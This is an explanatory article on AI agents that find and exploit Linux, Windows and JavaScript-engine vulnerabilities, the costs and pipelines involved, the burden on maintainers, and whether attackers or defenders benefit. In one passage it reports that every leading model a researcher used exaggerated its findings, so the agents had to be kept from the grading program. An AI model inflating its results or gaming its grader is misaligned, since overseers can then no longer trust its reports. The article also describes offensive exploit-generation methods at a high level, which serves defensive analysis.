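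Agents have also found new bugs in ksmbd this way. In April 2026, the researcher Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada reported that a team of agents had found more than 20 vulnerabilities in widely used software (AppSec Adventures, *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)*, 2026). Two of them, CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433, are in ksmbd. Both let a remote client make the server write past the end of a block of memory, and on servers that allow guest access, the client needs no account.

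Manizada's agents found the two bugs with a modified version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Their search of ksmbd, which used a verifier, took a couple of days. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found the bugs much faster in the same system. Every leading model Manizada used eventually exaggerated its results, so he had to prevent the agents from accessing the program that graded the findings. In a lab, he confirmed that one of the bugs corrupted neighboring kernel memory.

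These bugs are easier to reach than the logoff bug but simpler, because neither depends on timing between threads. Their discovery shows that agents can search ksmbd with much less human help than o3 had, but not that agents had become better at finding the kind of bug Heelan highlighted. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to find five confirmed kernel vulnerabilities. InfoQ (2026) lists ksmbd among the affected areas.

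Repeated sampling matters even with automatic checks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) counted a finding as a zero-day only if the agent's proof of concept crashed a reference version of Windows and a debugger recorded the crash. The agents found 146 distinct zero-days, but only 16 of them were found by more than one model. In the main experiment, the agents found just 58 of 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had already fixed. As with o3, one model's failure to find a bug is weak evidence that the code is safe.

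A crash proves that a bug exists but not how much damage an attacker could do. Of the 110 findings that still crashed the reference version in the main Windows experiment, 100 were in the categories for leaking information or crashing the machine, and only 6 were in the category for running an attacker's code remotely. When a bug depends on timing, an attempt to trigger it may also fail only because the two threads did not collide. An agent that required a crash could therefore discard a correct report of the logoff bug, which Heelan had accepted from reading the code.

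Lee Jia Jie's discovery of another Linux kernel bug in 2026 is a close comparison. Lee was an intern at STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore, and was working on the kernel for the first time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, he found a use-after-free in the code that schedules network packets, where one thread can free an entry that another is still reading. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), Lee wrote that he used AI to discover the bug, trigger an alarm from KASAN, the kernel's memory-error detector, and make the threads collide more reliably. He was less experienced than Heelan, though he had already written an exploit for a known kernel bug. He found that AI sped up the work but still had "clear blind spots", and that his own judgment was still crucial, especially for fine-tuning.

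## What did it mean for attackers and defenders?

In his 2025 post, Heelan explained how he found the bug and gave advice to vulnerability researchers, who work in both attack and defense. He did not report an exploit (a program that uses a bug to do something the software should not allow) or say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from o3.

Mualem (2025), in *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3*, wrote within a week that the discovery raised serious questions about AI in both defense and offense. Some commentators concluded that cheap searches would expose obscure software that nobody had thought worth attacking. An expert's time is expensive, so attackers have reason to spend it on widely used products. If a search costs a few dollars, they can also afford to try old drivers and little-known servers. In January 2026, Heelan said he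 was almost certain that an agent could produce working exploits for the built-in software of a huge number of routers and internet-connected cameras in less than a week.

Other commentators pointed out that developers can run the same search on their own code before they release it. Google's Big Sleep had already caught its SQLite bug before an official release. Developers can also delete code that few people need. According to TechSpot (2026), kernel maintainers removed a batch of old drivers in 2026, along with all support for ISDN, an old digital telephone standard. That code had contained dozens of CVEs.

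### Who checks the reports?

False reports are a much smaller burden for an attacker than for a maintainer. An attacker needs only one real bug and can throw the other reports away. A maintainer who ignores a report may leave a real bug in place, so someone has to read each one. Suppose Heelan's ratio of about 1:50 means 50 false reports for each real one. If 20 people had run his search and sent the kernel's maintainers every report, the maintainers would have received about 1,000 false reports and 20 copies of one correct report.

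Some projects were already receiving unfounded AI-written bug reports when Heelan published his post. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, was complaining publicly about them in May 2025. Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026.

Researchers can spare maintainers this work by checking reports before sending them, but then their own time becomes the limit. Carlini had this problem with the kernel bugs he found using Claude Code. As Michael Lynch reported in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini told a security conference in 2026 that he now had several remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. He had never found one before. One of them had been in the kernel's code for NFS, another file-sharing protocol, since 2003. Carlini also had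 hundreds of possible bugs that he hadn't had time to check. The maintainers didn't know about those, although anyone else with the same tool might have found them.

Reports to the kernel have increased at least tenfold in two years, from two or three a week to five to ten a day in 2026, according to TechSpot. In May 2026 Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

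Many of the bugs are real, however. The kernel's developers fixed about 500 CVEs per release for several years, then about 1,000 in Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2. AI tools found most of the bugs in recent releases. The vast majority of the CVEs are low priority or affect obsolete code, so maintainers now spend much of their time on reports that are correct but not very important.

They also have to review AI-written patches. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes reporting by The Register on Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer who announced in November that he would generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated submissions had gone from appearing weekly to making up half of what he saw in review.

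Torvalds was a little more hopeful that month. The lead developer of eBPF, which runs small programs in a restricted environment inside the kernel, had told him that eBPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, but he saw eBPF's progress as a sign that the situation might be starting to improve.

The kernel's developers have also given reporters more of the work. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes rules that Torvalds merged during the development of Linux 7.4. New reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. If a reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days, the maintainers will probably drop the report. Reporters must send any code that triggers the bug as plain text so that the maintainers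 can read it.

### Heelan's experiment with exploits

In January 2026 Heelan tested whether models could also exploit bugs. He built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a zero-day that another of his Opus 4.5 agents had found in QuickJS. He set up six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

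Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the parallel runs.

He attached two caveats to the results:

- QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The results suggested to him that models could exploit those too, now or soon, but nobody could be sure without trying.
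- The agents did not find new, general ways to defeat the protections. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, although the complete exploits were new.

Anthropic soon produced evidence on the first caveat by testing how often its models could exploit bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic wrote that the model was much better at finding and fixing bugs than at exploiting them. A month later it reported that its newer model, Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, so any advantage defenders had because models were poor at writing exploits did not last long. The experiment was still easier than taking over an up-to-date copy of Firefox, because the JavaScript engine is only one part of the browser.

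Heelan concluded that people should prepare for the "industrialisation" of much of offensive hacking. He expected that governments and criminal groups would soon be limited more by how many tokens they could use than by how many hackers they employed. He was not certain of this, but thought it better to prepare unnecessarily than to be caught unprepared.

His argument applies only to tasks that meet two conditions. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to learn from its failures. There must also be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check the result. Writing exploits meets both conditions. In some of Heelan's scenarios, for example, the exploit had to open a shell that made a network connection. QuickJS could not normally do either, so if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

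The argument applies less well to moving around inside a live network. An agent can fail thousands of times on its own copy of QuickJS and use only the attempt that works, but in someone else's network, one wrong action can alert defenders, who may then remove the attacker permanently. Heelan acknowledged that his experiment showed less about such tasks, which include staying hidden and stealing data.

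Heelan suggested watching for progress in automating the work of engineers who keep large production systems running. Like an attacker inside a victim's network, an agent doing that job cannot experiment freely, because deleting the live database would be a permanent failure. If companies began selling agents that fully automated this work using general-purpose models, he would think it more likely that the same models could operate inside a victim's network. He knew of no such product in January 2026.

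Heelan's position had changed since May 2025, when he told expert researchers that machines were not about to replace them. But his later argument builds on his earlier comparison with fuzzing, in which wrong answers do no harm if something filters them out. Heelan had to do the filtering himself in 2025, while a program did it in the QuickJS experiment, so he could get more exploits by spending more money. He reached his budget limit before he reached the limit of what the models could do.

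### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Heelan also thought that nobody had a clear idea of what current models could do, because most evaluations used security puzzles, artificial systems or old bugs. He asked AI companies to use a very large number of tokens on real targets, such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many exploits this produced, even if it was zero.

OpenAI published the results of such a search on 4 November 2026, in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. In October it had run a system of agents on the kernel, using an unreleased model specialized for security. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Scouts chose promising code, analysts looked for faults in it, and triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected bug in a virtual machine. Exploit agents then tried to gain root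 access, which is full control of the machine. The system also drafted patches. Heelan had done the scouts' job by hand for o3. The scouts narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number that remained at each stage:

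| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits, including variants | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited for root access | 948 |

The agents reproduced about 75% of the suspected bugs, and the maintainers never had to look at the 584 that the agents did not reproduce. In Heelan's first experiment, about 22% of o3's reports were correct, and he had to read them all to find out which.

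All 948 vulnerabilities are local, meaning that an attacker must already have limited access to the machine, but a local bug can turn a minor break-in into a complete one. An attacker can reach the logoff bug over a network, so the two results do not measure quite the same ability.

The whole process cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 for each vulnerability exploited. In July, OpenAI had used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to exploit 166 vulnerabilities for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per vulnerability fell by almost 60% in three months. OpenNET notes that hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind. Those prizes suggest how far the price has dropped, although they don't measure what the work costs a human expert.

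Most of the exploits worked against a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections turned on. OpenAI also tried exploits in the environment for kernelCTF, a Google competition that uses a hardened system with fewer parts exposed to attack. Only 21 of the root exploits succeeded there. That is still a high number, since human and other competitors had demonstrated 26 in all of 2026. The drop is also evidence that defenders benefit from turning off unneeded parts of the kernel, even against bugs nobody has found yet.

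The search comes close to what Heelan had asked for. It looked for new bugs in a real target, and OpenAI also tried to exploit the bugs, as he had suggested. It covered Linux but not Firefox.

Fixing the bugs took longer than finding them. When OpenAI's ten days of searching and analysis ended, the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were being discussed in public. If these groups do not overlap, the other 545 vulnerabilities, more than half, had no fix, no patch in preparation, and no public discussion. The figures include kernel developers' independent work, so they do not show how many of OpenAI's own patches the maintainers had accepted.

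OpenAI had a draft patch for each of the 948, but a patch is harder to check automatically than an exploit. A program can confirm that an exploit no longer works, but the patch may still leave another way to reach the same bug. Heelan's first Kerberos patch had this flaw, and the maintainers still accepted it. People therefore checked each of OpenAI's exploits and patches, and Fikar points out in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the kernel's maintainers then have to review the patches too. More tokens will produce more exploits, but not necessarily fixes at the same rate.

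### Which side gains more?

Firefox is a good example of what defenders can gain. The number of security fixes in the browser rose to 423 in April 2026. Each fix permanently takes a bug away from attackers on the machines that receive it. If a program contains a limited number of bugs and its developers keep searching, new ones should eventually become hard to find. eBPF's lead developer said that fixes were overtaking bug reports, which is an early sign that this may be possible for part of the kernel.

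The rest of the kernel does not seem close to that point. OpenAI exploited more than five times as many vulnerabilities in its October search as in its July one, despite three more months of fixes. The newer model may have found bugs that the older one missed. If so, future models may find bugs in programs where today's models find none.

If different people find the same bugs, a defender who searches first can remove most of what an attacker would find. Kernel developers now assume that several researchers will often find the same AI-discovered bug within a single day. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security companies Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. But in the Windows kernel study described earlier, different models mostly found different zero-days. Some bugs may be easy for everyone to find while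 many others turn up only occasionally, so defenders would benefit from searching repeatedly and with more than one model.

The assumption about duplicates has changed how the kernel handles disclosure. Reporters must now treat a bug found with AI as public from the start. They post the fix openly, without explaining how to exploit the bug, and privately send the maintainers the code that triggers it. According to Rudra, others may already be working on an exploit, so secrecy would only delay the fix. But a public fix also shows attackers where to look. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners instead spent two months coordinating the response and prepared protections before disclosing the flaws.

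A public fix most helps people who install it quickly, and many cannot. The 6.6 kernel series went more than six months without the logoff fix, while attackers could read the fix and Heelan's explanation of the bug. The large number of patches makes such delays more likely. Microsoft fixed a record 974 flaws in September 2026. The Register reported that companies were receiving many more patches than their IT teams could handle, and that attackers were increasingly targeting flaws that AI had found.

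So defenders probably gain more where developers search their own code continuously and updates install automatically, as in most browsers. Attackers probably gain more from servers and devices that run the same old software for months or years. The routers and cameras Heelan mentions are an obvious case, because a fix doesn't help owners who never install it.

Defenders also have a head start while developers still control the strongest models. Before releasing its security model, OpenAI could use it on the kernel, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block users. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The Qwen model that found Manizada's two ksmbd bugs was open-weight, and he reported them only eleven months after Heelan's post.
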